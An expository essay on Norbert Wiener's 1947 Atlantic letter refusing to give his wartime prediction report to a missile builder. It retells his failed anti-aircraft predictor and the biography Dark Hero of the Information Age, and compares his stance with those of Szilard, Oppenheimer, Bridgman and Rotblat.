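# Norbert Wiener's 1947 refusal of military research, as told in the biography Dark Hero of the Information Age

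## Wiener's war work and the biography that retells it

"A Scientist Rebels" is an open letter by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947. In it Wiener refused to give an aircraft company a copy of a report he had written during the Second World War, because the company wanted it for work on guided missiles. He also announced that he would publish no further work that militarists might misuse. The report came out of an attempt to build a better aiming device for anti-aircraft guns. The device failed, but the mathematics behind it proved useful for many other things, including weapons. The journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman retold the refusal in their 2005 biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*.

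Wiener (1894–1964) first became famous as a child. His father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, drilled him at home in Greek, Latin, mathematics and science, and told the newspapers about the results. Wiener entered Tufts University at eleven, graduated at fourteen and had a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and stayed for the rest of his life. In the 1920s he worked out how likely a particle jostled in a liquid is to follow any given path. Mark Williams sketches this result in MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005). In The New York Review of Books (2005), the physicist Freeman Dyson traces the war work to the same result, because an aircraft under fire also follows a wiggly path that one can describe only by its probabilities. After the war Wiener founded cybernetics, his name for the study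 of control and communication in animals and machines.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, while German bombers were attacking Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Bush had founded the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised civilian research on weapons. According to Mindell's history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), the committee issued a contract on December 1, 1940 for a general mathematical theory of prediction. Wiener used the contract to hire Julian Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked at IBM and at the instrument maker Sperry.

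A heavy anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds to reach its target, so the gunner had to aim at the place where the aircraft would be by then. The simplest method is to multiply the aircraft's measured velocity by the shell's flight time and add the result to its measured position. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the committee, explained that this was not good enough because no pilot flies a perfectly straight line through moving air, no instrument tracks perfectly, and a small initial error grows during the shell's flight. If the tracker misjudges the speed by two yards per second, the shell is forty yards off after twenty seconds, which was the limit of what Wiener counted as a hit.

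Wiener's first idea was an electrical circuit whose output would run ahead of its input. He tested it on Bush's differential analyzer, an early computing machine at MIT. The circuit predicted straight tracks well, but when the track turned a corner the prediction overshot enormously, and enlarging the circuit made the overshoot grow exponentially. Greater accuracy on straight tracks meant less stability at corners, so Wiener looked for the best compromise, which required a number that measured how bad a prediction was.

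Wiener chose to measure error by the mean square error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over time. He knew this measure suited gunnery badly. "One miss is as useless as another," he wrote, whereas squaring makes a wide miss count far more than a narrow one. He used it because he could do the mathematics with squares and had found no manageable way to work with hits directly.

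The method itself was statistical. Record the aircraft's track at one-second intervals. Multiply each number in the record by the number a fixed time later, and average the products. This average, the autocorrelation, measures how closely the motion at one moment is tied to the motion some seconds on. From the autocorrelations at different intervals one can calculate a set of weights, *Y*, and the predicted position twenty seconds ahead is a weighted sum of the present position and the ten before it:

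*X*(n+20) = *Y*₀*X*(n) + *Y*₁*X*(n−1) + … + *Y*₁₀*X*(n−10)

The weights minimize the mean square error, provided that the next flight statistically resembles the recorded ones. Wiener acknowledged that this condition was a question of fact that no theorem could settle.

Wiener set out the general theory in a separate report of February 1942, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, which the aircraft company would later ask for. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time. The report's yellow covers and difficulty earned it the nickname "Yellow Peril". The committee had 300 copies circulated as a classified memorandum, according to Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015), a magazine for engineers. Little of it concerns guns. Wiener treated a message and the noise that corrupts it as two time series known only through their statistics, and showed how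 to design a filter that would remove the noise and predict the message in one operation. The same mathematics applies to a telephone line, an economic series or a machine steering itself towards a target. History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* records that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, credited the report with the first clear formulation of communication as a statistical problem. Wiener acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had reached an essentially similar method somewhat earlier. MIT Press published the text openly in 1949.

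### Why the device never saw combat

Lacking real flight data, Bigelow built a machine to imitate it. A spot of light moved across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot, using a control designed to mislead the hand. Nobody could follow the light accurately, so the errors were irregular but statistically steady, rather like the track of an aircraft. In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor to members of the committee. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, recalled feeling as if his mind were being read. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who supervised the work, wondered in his diary whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

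The device could not predict far enough ahead. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, told Najafi that Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. Wiener and Bigelow toured military sites to gather better data. This annoyed Weaver, who called them "two infants" and suggested filing the episode under "innocents abroad". They came back with recordings of two flights from Camp Davis in North Carolina, numbered 303 and 304, and tested the theory on them.

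Wiener's method competed with a much cruder one, the memory-point method, which Hendrik Bode had developed at Bell Laboratories. The version Wiener tested drew a straight line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier to its current position and extended the line by twenty seconds. On course 303, the flight from which he had calculated his weights, Wiener's method scored 43 hits and the memory point 41. His predictions were closer 67 percent of the time, but many of those improvements turned a wide miss into a narrower one. On course 304, with the weights from 303, his method scored 48 hits and the memory point 53. In January 1943 he reported on a further version, which used the statistics of both flights to correct a memory-point prediction. It scored 72 hits over the two courses, compared with 77 for the plain ten-second memory point.

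Wiener wrote that his methods brought no practical improvement and that long-range predictors had reached the point of diminishing returns. He was convinced that the main reason was that an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing course within twenty seconds, whether or not the pilot means it to. A fair test would need dozens and probably hundreds of recorded flights, and any large gain would come too late to matter in the war. The committee ended the project that month.

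This is a less flattering story than the one in Dyson's review, where the army took a simpler device from Bell Laboratories because it could not wait for the more sophisticated one. Haste may well have mattered, but the simpler method did about as well on the only real flights that Wiener tested. Mindell is not wholly satisfied with the technical explanation. Wiener's two contracts had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of the committee's spending on fire control, and Weaver thought highly of the theory. Mindell wonders whether the committee distrusted a left-leaning Jewish professor who disliked secrecy, but says that the surviving documents do not confirm it. The hit counts are reason enough for not building the gun predictor, but they explain less well why the committee dropped such inexpensive research altogether.

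### From the gun to cybernetics and the bomb

Cybernetics grew out of this failed work. Since nobody on the ground could question an enemy pilot, Wiener had treated pilot and aircraft as a single machine and studied only how it moved. He came to think of the gunner in the same way. Both continually corrected their own errors, a process engineers call feedback, and Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth began to look for the same loops in the nervous system. Mindell cautions that the idea was not Wiener's alone, since the engineer Harold Hazen had suggested in May 1941 that the human operator be studied as a component of the control system.

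Wiener had no part in the atomic bomb, but his wartime papers show little sign that he objected to military research as such. In 1942 he asked for a larger staff, and in the January 1943 letter in which he reported failure, he "most definitely" recommended that the armed services take up the study in their long-term programme. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 changed his mind. By Dyson's account, he was outraged, held the scientists who had made the bomb partly to blame, and saw in it an example of what could happen to his own subject. In this account, he feared that computers and automatic machinery, developed in secret for generals and corporations, might lead to something worse. In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener wrote that he had decided to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". Dyson also believes that the fear had been growing in him for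 many years before the bomb, which is possible but does not fit easily with the recommendation of 1943.

### The biography

Conway and Siegelman had written on psychological and social subjects before they turned to Wiener, and they spent eight years on the book. The mathematician Philip Davis, who had sat in on Wiener's lectures as a student, reviewed it for his profession's newspaper. Davis (2005) notes in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* that the publisher's stated aim was to rescue Wiener from obscurity. The biographers' great advantage was the help of Wiener's daughters, Barbara and Peggy, who had not been on speaking terms with his widow, Margaret. After Margaret died in 1989, the daughters opened Wiener's private papers to them and gave them interviews. Conway and Siegelman also interviewed most of the surviving witnesses.

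Several accounts of Wiener's life preceded Conway and Siegelman's. Wiener had written two volumes of autobiography. In 1980, Steve Heims published a joint life of Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann, which is mainly about politics and which Dyson thought too eager to make one man good and the other evil. Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had worked with Wiener and edited his collected papers, then wrote a life that explains the mathematics. Masani (1990) gives the gun work its own chapter, *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*. Dyson considers Masani's book the best of the three biographies as scholarship. That left Conway and Siegelman to write about Wiener's private life: his domineering father, his swings between elation and depression, and his unhappy marriage.

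Reviewers disagreed about the quality of the biography. Davis highly recommended it to anyone who wanted to know Wiener as a person, and referred readers who wanted theorems to Masani. Dyson thought that it brought Wiener to life, but that it read more like a novel than a conventional biography, and that its authors, being "ignorant of mathematics", could not show in detail what he had done. Brown (2006), in a review for physicists also titled *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, called the book a valuable contribution but criticized its structure. The family is at the centre of the story until the early 1950s, when Margaret drops out of it, and the later chapters on India and the Soviet Union never quite connect with what came before. Williams, in MIT Technology Review, called it an "inadequate book" by authors unable to think deeply or write well, and as proof quoted their sentence about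 "a dark hero who has fallen through the cracks in the information age". *Publishers Weekly* had quoted the same sentence in praise, in an extract reprinted in the Cybernetics Society's *Recent Reviews of "Dark Hero of the Information Age"*.

The refusal of 1947 is not the centre of the book. Davis counts two chapters on Wiener the rebel and the FBI's interest in him, while Dyson considers Wiener's 1951 break with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch the centrepiece. Brown's review does not mention the refusal at all. The refusal matters more in the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville's reading. He finds two theses in the book, one that Wiener's personality was damaged and another about how that personality brought cybernetics down. Glanville enjoyed the book greatly but remained unconvinced, judging the second thesis "too simple and too unitary".

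Glanville also writes that Conway and Siegelman trace Wiener's fear of his own invention to several bad experiences in which the establishment passed over his work for something worse. His example is the predictor, supposedly about ten times as accurate as Bell's. If the biography says this, it is wrong about the predictor, because by Wiener's own counts the two methods were within a few hits of each other. Wiener may still have felt slighted. But in a later article for Technology and Society, Conway and Siegelman themselves begin the story of the refusal with the atomic bomb. That is the better explanation, because two and a half years before Hiroshima, with his project failing, Wiener was still urging the armed services to carry on the research.

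## The letter of January 1947 and its argument

By 1946 the wartime report was out of print, and a scientist working on controlled missiles (Wiener's term for guided missiles) wrote to Wiener for a copy. Wiener refused in a letter of about 700 words, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

### Who asked, and how the letter reached print

Accounts differ on whom the scientist worked for. Davis's review of the biography and Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006) both name Boeing. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) that Wiener had refused "an Air Force request in 1946". Wolk was almost certainly wrong, because the *Atlantic*'s editor introduced the man as "a research scientist of a great aircraft corporation". Wiener also invited him to apply to the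 government body that owned the report, which makes more sense if he was an outsider than if he was an officer. It is less certain that the corporation was Boeing, since neither Wiener nor the editor named it.

Wiener's later account muddles the date. In *I Am a Mathematician*, Wiener (1956) places the request in a "complex of events" that began in the autumn of 1944, recounts it before he gets to Hiroshima, and remembers it as a request for his newer work. But the letter discusses Hiroshima and concerns a wartime paper that was already out of print. The letter is better evidence than a memory ten years old because it was written at the time. The order matters because the bomb could not have prompted a refusal that came before it.

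Wiener showed the letter to a colleague with "a flair for journalism", who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic Monthly* as the basis for a longer article. Wiener later admitted that he had not thought out how deeply he was committing himself, while the colleague was committing himself "to nothing at all". If he had thought it out, he might have hesitated, though he supposed he would have dismissed the hesitation as cowardice. The editor presented the letter as a protest against "indiscriminate rearmament" and told readers, generously, that Wiener's ideas had helped to develop theories "essential in winning the war", although his gun predictor never saw combat.

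### The argument

Wiener starts from the custom that scholars give scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it, and he counts this exchange of ideas among the great traditions of science. He then argues that the custom has become dangerous. The government's policy, "say in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki", had shown that to provide information "is not a necessarily innocent act", so he argues that a scientist whose answer can help to kill people has to consider who is asking.

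His evidence is what happened to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. In such work, he writes, the scientist "ends by putting unlimited powers in the hands of the people" he is least inclined to trust with them. This wording comes from a reprint of the letter in Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), citing the *Atlantic* page, has a harsher version that explicitly holds the scientist answerable, in which he ends "with the responsibility for having put" those powers there.

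Wiener also claims more generally that, in the present state of civilization, spreading information about a weapon makes it "practically certain" that someone will use it. The atomic bomb supports this, but poison gas was a major counterexample. Germany had it throughout the Second World War and did not drop it on cities. Wiener knew this. In his autobiography he recalls thinking, during the bomb project, that it might produce radioactive poisons that international morality would forbid his own country to use, just as it had kept the Germans from using gas. His argument needed only the weaker claim that spreading the information makes use more likely.

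Wiener's boldest premise is that the missile's practical use "can only be to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". He calls it a "still imperfect supplement" to the atomic bomb and germ warfare, and says it gives American civilians no protection. He argues that owning such weapons can only endanger the country by encouraging "the tragic insolence" of the military mind.

This was a fair description of the missiles most people had heard of in 1946. Germany had fired V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets at London and Antwerp, and neither could reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. But missiles can also be used to shoot down bombers. Wiener had wanted to make anti-aircraft guns better at this, and his mathematics of prediction applies directly to it. Boeing was developing such a missile at the time, the Ground-to-Air Pilotless Aircraft. If the request did come from Boeing, Wiener may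 have been refusing to help with the same task he had volunteered for in 1940, defending people against bombers.

Wiener does not discuss deterrence either, the idea that a country can keep missiles to discourage attack. In 1962, Wolk credited scientists with having given the United States this deterrent. Wiener partly answers this point in his autobiography. He argues that by using the bomb, America had signaled to every other country that its independence depended on getting one too, so keeping the bomb to deter rivals also leads more countries to become rivals.

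Wiener's conclusion holds despite these weaknesses. He does not wish to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", so he must take responsibility for whom he tells about his ideas. The argument requires only a serious chance that his work will help to kill civilians, and a theory for steering missiles at bombers could also help to steer them at towns.

Wiener then concedes that his refusal will stop nothing. The government owns the report and may supply it, and the man who asked for it can get it anyway "with sufficient effort", so Wiener is protesting only "pro forma". He is glad that the report is hard to find, because the request has given him an occasion to raise the moral issue in public. More consequentially, he also says he does not expect to publish any further work that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

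### Military secrecy and self-censorship

Wiener also attacks military secrecy in the letter, though he is withholding information himself. During the war the armed services had restricted talk between scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project. He writes that if this continued in peacetime, it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. He grants that he is censoring his own ideas and that readers may find this high-handed, but he refuses to submit to "a censorship in which I do not participate".

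Wiener's objection to imposed secrecy and his self-censorship are consistent if the issue is who decides what to withhold. A scientist who may not talk to the people in the next laboratory cannot know what he is helping to make, and so cannot take responsibility for it. If he censors himself, he knows what he is withholding and makes the decision himself. But a physiologist who needs a paper is no better off if its author withholds it than if a general does, and if many scientists followed Wiener's example, the free exchange he wanted to protect would shrink. He says that the limits on exchange should be "as intelligent as possible" but offers no rule for setting them.

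Wiener was less strict in practice than in his letter. At about the same time, he lectured to mathematicians at Princeton's bicentennial meeting on prediction theory, the subject of the wartime report he had refused to send the engineer. He knew that the military could eventually use the material, and counted on "the abstractness of my presentation and the natural inertia" of his colleagues to delay that. A lecture is less useful to a missile designer than the full report, but abstractness offered little protection, since the report was notoriously hard to read and the engineer still wanted it.

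After the war Wiener also considered suppressing his work on automatic machinery, but decided that he could not. He wrote in the autobiography that his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself", and that other people would reach them, very possibly with less attention to the social dangers. Kolmogorov, for example, had reached prediction theory before him. Triclot considers Wiener's position difficult, if not contradictory, because Wiener knew that invention had become collective yet wanted to hold the individual inventor responsible for it. Withholding work may still keep a scientist from being complicit in its use, which was all that Wiener claimed for his refusal to share the report, but it is a poor way to prevent others from gaining the knowledge.

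### How later writers retell the letter

Conway and Siegelman summarised the letter in a 2014 keynote, which Technology and Society printed in abridged form. They said Wiener declared that he "would no longer allow any of his work" to serve irresponsible militarists, and "urged other scientists to join him". Both claims go further than Wiener did. He said that he could not keep the wartime report from anyone determined to have it, and his pledge covered only future publications. He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make "their own independent decisions" if the same thing happened to them.

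Wiener presumably wanted some people to follow the example he set by publishing his refusal. But his wording fits his argument. He objected to other people deciding what he might disclose, so it would have been odd to end the letter by deciding for his colleagues. The minor mistake is in the keynote, a short talk given nine years after the biography appeared, and does not show how the biography puts the point.

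Other writers overstate what the letter says. Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, describes it as a statement of Wiener's "refusal to cooperate with the government", but Wiener was refusing a company employee, whom he referred to the government for the report. Triclot writes that Wiener "swears" not to publish harmful work, but Wiener wrote that he did not expect to.

Accounts also disagree about how original Wiener's position was. Triclot finds his opposition to the arms race "not a very original position", because it matched that of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* considers him unusual among technologists in holding each one individually responsible for the uses of his work. Both can be right, because many scientists wanted governments to control the bomb, and that view did not require them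 to refuse a colleague's request.

### A critic on the left

Fenwick (1947), an admirer of Wiener, made the most searching early criticism of the letter in *Pure Science*, a two-part column for the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*. He first called the letter the creed of "an honest and courageous man" at a time when most intellectuals were showing cowardice or confusion. A week later he criticized its reasoning. He mentioned that others with lower moral standards and more consistent logic had already attacked Wiener successfully, but did not name them.

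Fenwick asked whether suppressing some results did not mean suppressing all new ones, since nobody could tell which would prove militarily useful. Wiener's report illustrates the difficulty, since it began with anti-aircraft guns and now interested a missile builder. Wiener could reply that he had judged the request and not the mathematics, because the man had told him what it was for. That is a sound defence of the refusal, but not of the pledge about future work. A published paper reaches readers whose purposes its author will never learn, and if Wiener had withheld everything that *might* do damage, he could have published very little applied mathematics.

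Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn missiles and condone "similar carnage" through area bombing, the wartime practice of setting whole districts of a city on fire. This criticism is less fair, because Wiener rejects the bombing of defenceless peoples in the letter without specifying the kind of bomb. But he does single out the missile, and he gave no reason why it was worse until 1956. He wrote then that there was very little difference between an atomic bomb and a heavy conventional raid for the people underneath. But earlier wars had needed the sustained effort of millions, whereas a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at no immediate risk to themselves. This reasoning applies to long-range missiles at least as well as to the atomic bomb.

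Fenwick has the stronger argument about blame. Wiener wrote of "irresponsible militarists", but scientists, including Einstein, had brought nuclear fission to the government's attention and pressed for the research. Wiener concedes in the letter that the bomb's makers handed over the power, but not that they had first proposed it.

Fenwick's larger complaint was that one man's refusal could not matter. Research had become collective and expensive. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts, and only big business or the state could now pay for significant work. He therefore called such refusals "a brave but utopian gesture" and saw socialism as the remedy. Wiener had already admitted that his refusal was a gesture. Fenwick's argument also applied much less to Wiener, a mathematician who could do important work without a large laboratory,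 than to an experimental physicist.

By August the argument had moved on to funding. *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947), a discussion by the physicist Louis Ridenour and Einstein, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the same issue as an article by Wiener against military funding of education and science. Wiener had not raised funding in the letter, but he had encountered the issue within days of its publication.

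### The Harvard symposium

Before the letter appeared, Wiener had agreed to speak at a symposium on large calculating machines at Harvard. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), a report with the programme and a list of registrants, gives the dates as January 7–10 and the sponsors as Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. The student newspaper's report of the opening day, *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, names the same sponsors. *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, by Ginger Strand, a biographer of Vonnegut and his brother, mistakenly places the symposium at MIT.

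The military connection was substantial. Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's new Computation Laboratory, showed the 336 participants a machine his staff were building for the Bureau of Ordnance, and a rear admiral gave one of the opening addresses. One paper was on firing tables, which gunners use to aim.

According to Wiener, an unwanted job offer forced him to act. A former MIT colleague in California had recommended him, without asking, to lead or advise a computing project there. The project was formally under the Bureau of Standards, but Wiener was sure that the armed services would take over its machines for years. The job would also have meant secrecy, police inquiries into his opinions and administrative duties, which he thought would have broken him within months. He refused with the *Atlantic* letter in mind, though he admits he would probably have done so anyway because he did not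 see himself as an administrator.

Then he remembered the Harvard meeting, about two weeks off. He told Aiken that he could not "accept one sort of a military association and reject another", and asked to withdraw. Aiken agreed, but he only crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programmes, which then went to the participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether his withdrawal was connected to his letter. He said that it was, and that Aiken had consented to it. When the reporters went on to Aiken, he concluded that Wiener had plotted to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal. The only full account of this quarrel is Wiener's own, and it naturally favours him. His name is missing from the published programme, however, which supports his claim that he withdrew.

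Wiener's withdrawal from the symposium went well beyond his letter, in which he had promised to be careful about what he disclosed but had not mentioned where he would speak or who might sponsor the event. Others close to the wartime work did not treat the sponsorship as a reason to stay away. Bigelow, his partner on the predictor, registered, as did Shannon, and Stibitz, who had marvelled at the predictor in 1942, gave a paper.

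### "Report on the Barnhouse Effect"

Dyson writes that the letter immediately made Wiener as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy. According to Strand, it made a big impression in Schenectady, New York, where the future novelist Kurt Vonnegut worked for General Electric and his brother Bernard was a scientist in its research laboratory. The scientists Vonnegut knew there often discussed whether dropping the bomb had been right and whether its builders were as guilty as the generals. Many readers admired Wiener's vow of noncompliance, but it also disturbed people because they thought knowledge belonged to everyone. The matter concerned Vonnegut personally because Bernard had discovered a way of seeding clouds to make rain or snow, and the military was already interested in controlling the weather.

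In Vonnegut's story "Report on the Barnhouse Effect", published in 1950, a professor playing dice finds that he can move things with his mind. He practises until he can knock down buildings from miles away, then offers the power to the government for the good of humanity, but the generals see only a weapon. In a test they have him destroy ten V-2 rockets and fifty radio-controlled bombers and disarm 120 ships. While they celebrate, he slips away, leaving a manifesto. "As the first superweapon with a conscience," he writes, "I am removing myself" from the national stockpile.

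Strand hears Wiener's tone in the manifesto and sees the politics of the world government movement in its demands. The likeness is strong, but Vonnegut removed the weakness that Wiener had admitted in his own case. Wiener's report was in government files, where anyone with the right connections could ask for it, but Barnhouse carries his discovery in his head, so the army loses it when he leaves. Barnhouse also announces that he will use his power to make governments obey the United Nations, something Wiener never proposed.

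## How scientists of the atomic bomb era answered the same question

Vonnegut's Barnhouse walks out on the army and then tries to destroy the world's weapons. Most real scientists who worried about the bomb tried to change government policy, and very few refused work or withheld information. Conway and Siegelman compare Wiener with the mathematician John von Neumann, according to Dyson's review in The New York Review of Books. Triclot compares him with the scientists' movement, the campaign for civilian and international control of atomic energy that veterans of the bomb project began in 1945. The evidence on Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Percy Bridgman and Joseph Rotblat comes from their own words and actions and from the work of later historians.

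### Szilard and control by governments

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped start the bomb project. In 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results on nuclear fission, so that Germany would not see them, and he led the effort to alert President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. By March 1945 he was worried about what the bomb would do to the United States. He set out his fears in a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before receiving it. In May Szilard took it to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.

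Excerpts from the memorandum appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, alongside Szilard's *To Stalin*. Szilard wrote in the memorandum that American strength had rested on building more tanks, aircraft and guns than anyone else. Atomic bombs would end that advantage, because any major power could afford enough of them to destroy all of an enemy's cities in one attack, and more bombs would add little. Thirty million Americans lived in cities of over 250,000 people. An enemy could smuggle bombs into these cities by truck in peacetime, and rockets might later deliver them from great distances. Each side would fear that the other might strike first, and this fear could start a war even if both sides meant well. Szilard expected the first bomb dropped on Japan to set off the arms race.

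Szilard proposed inspections in every country, including the United States. If countries gave up atomic power, tracking uranium ore would be almost enough. If they kept it, American and British agents would have to be free to enter any factory in Russia, and Russian agents any factory in America or Britain. The system would also depend on physicists and engineers reporting violations by their own governments, so he wanted guarantees of safety for them and their families. Wiener, by contrast, would later ask scientists to consider disclosing less.

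In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition to President Truman against using the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had first seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. It failed, and after the war the scientists' movement argued for control by law and treaty. Its members had a practical reason not to rely on withholding knowledge. In October 1945 the physicist Wendell Furry told a Harvard audience that research scientists all over the world knew the bomb's basic principles and that no single secret would make it easier to copy, according to the student newspaper's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). If Furry was right, it was too late to control the physics, so governments had to control mines and factories.

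Triclot argues that Wiener shared this movement's core position, though not all of its views. Until the Korean War, Wiener wrote articles against the arms race and in favour of an international agreement on atomic energy. He had no special knowledge of nuclear weapons and no particular role in the movement, and spoke as a respected scientist. Triclot's account is fair to those articles but fits "A Scientist Rebels" less well. In that letter, Wiener shares the movement's alarm about rearmament but proposes no law or treaty. His position there is closer to what Triclot calls the inventor's responsibility for his invention. Triclot discusses this idea mainly in connection with Wiener's warnings about automation, and says it left Wiener mostly alone.

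By the autumn of 1947 the United States and the Soviet Union had deadlocked, and Szilard wrote an open letter to Stalin, something the movement had not tried. He would have preferred to send it privately, but the Logan Act of 1799 restricts private citizens' dealings with foreign governments, so he asked the Attorney General for permission and did not get it. Holles (1947), in a script for the Chicago radio station WBBM, told listeners that nobody had explained why. Szilard then published the letter in the *Bulletin*.

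Szilard proposed that Stalin speak directly to the American people, perhaps once a month, and invite Truman to address the Russians as often. Over time Stalin would set out a complete postwar settlement. Washington could ask for changes to any point if Moscow could ask for something in return. Critics asked why Szilard had not written to Truman. He answered that he could predict how Americans would respond to a generous Russian offer but had no basis for predicting how the Soviet government would respond to an American one. The *Bulletin*'s editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, foresaw accusations of naivety and called the plan an attempt to conjure a miracle. Szilard wrote that he would have published it even if it did not have "one chance in a thousand" of being seriously considered in Russia, because he did not want to watch a catastrophe approach without trying to stop it.

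Wiener had also published a protest that he expected to change little. But he could carry out his refusal himself, whereas Szilard needed Stalin to act on his proposal.

### Oppenheimer and Bridgman on what a scientist owes

In November 1947, ten months after Wiener's letter appeared, Oppenheimer lectured at MIT, where Wiener taught. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and built the bomb. The lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), is best known for his statement that physicists "have known sin" and cannot lose that knowledge. He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but doubted it would have troubled physicists as deeply. The physics of the bomb, he explained, had come "straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

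Oppenheimer came close to arguing that scientists should not refuse such work. He said a scientist cannot foresee what his research will do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge, and that nobody takes up or gives up a line of work for such reasons anyway. He thought that taking responsibility for the results had achieved very little and would achieve little in future. It came to hardly more than telling scholars to be "properly uncomfortable", and at worst it gave them an excuse to meddle in subjects they knew nothing about. In his view, a scientist's true responsibility was to the "integrity and vigor of his science", and scientists also had a duty, at least collectively, to communicate what they found. He called the belief that this would lead to good uses "a tragic naivete".

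He was no more hopeful that scientists could solve the problem of peace by scientific methods, since they had no experiments that would expose their mistakes. The *Bulletin* issue that reprinted the lecture contained some support for his view. It reported that at the United Nations in January 1948 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had insisted on banning atomic weapons before agreeing on how to control them, while the British wanted the controls to be working first.

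Wiener had already conceded that his refusal would achieve little, and wanted only to take no part in the killing. He also knew the intended use of the research, because the man who wanted the finished report had told him it was for missiles. Oppenheimer's point about foresight does not describe Los Alamos well either, because the physicists there were deliberately making a bomb.

Oppenheimer's argument is much stronger against Wiener's pledge about future publications, and Fenwick had already raised the same difficulty with that pledge. Many scientists whose journal papers led to the bomb could not have known where their work would lead.

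Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, went further in *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, which the *Bulletin* printed in the same issue as the lecture. The philosopher Jalloh gives the fullest account of his position in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024). Bridgman distinguished causing something from being morally responsible for it. He argued that if scientists had a moral duty to ensure that society used their discoveries well, society would have a right to demand this of them and to punish those who failed, and he denied that it had such a right. He thought that only individuals really existed, and that a tolerant society could not claim people's labour merely because they were able to help. He also thought that science needed complete freedom, which such a duty would restrict, and that politicians could already exercise control by deciding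 which research to fund and which industries to regulate. He had taken the same position at Harvard in October 1945, when he placed responsibility for the bomb on the government. In 1948 *Time* quoted him as saying that if anybody should feel guilty it was God, who "put the facts there".

Bridgman's position is compatible with Wiener's refusal. Bridgman objected to duties that other people impose, and on Jalloh's reading he allowed scientists to take on responsibility voluntarily. By that standard, nobody could force Wiener to help a missile builder. The two men differed on whether a scientist does anything wrong by answering such a request without asking what it is for. Wiener thought this could be wrong, while Bridgman left the question to the government.

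Bridgman was also much more involved in work on the bomb than he let people believe. In October 1942 he told Oppenheimer that he was dissatisfied with his war work and wanted something more intensive. From late 1943 he measured how uranium compounds, and later plutonium, behaved under extreme pressure. Jalloh finds that this kind of work contributed directly to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze the core. When Bridgman won the Nobel Prize in 1946, he told the press that his war work had been on armour steel. Secrecy may explain this answer, since the relevant papers in Harvard's archive remained classified until 1974. Jalloh argues that Bridgman did not betray his principles, because he had chosen to put his science at the service of the war. That is consistent, but it means that Bridgman's principle protects a scientist's choice to volunteer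 for weapons work as fully as it protects Wiener's refusal.

### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In his 1985 essay *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviets were allies and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. He stayed until late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their project. He then asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

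Rotblat also asked why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

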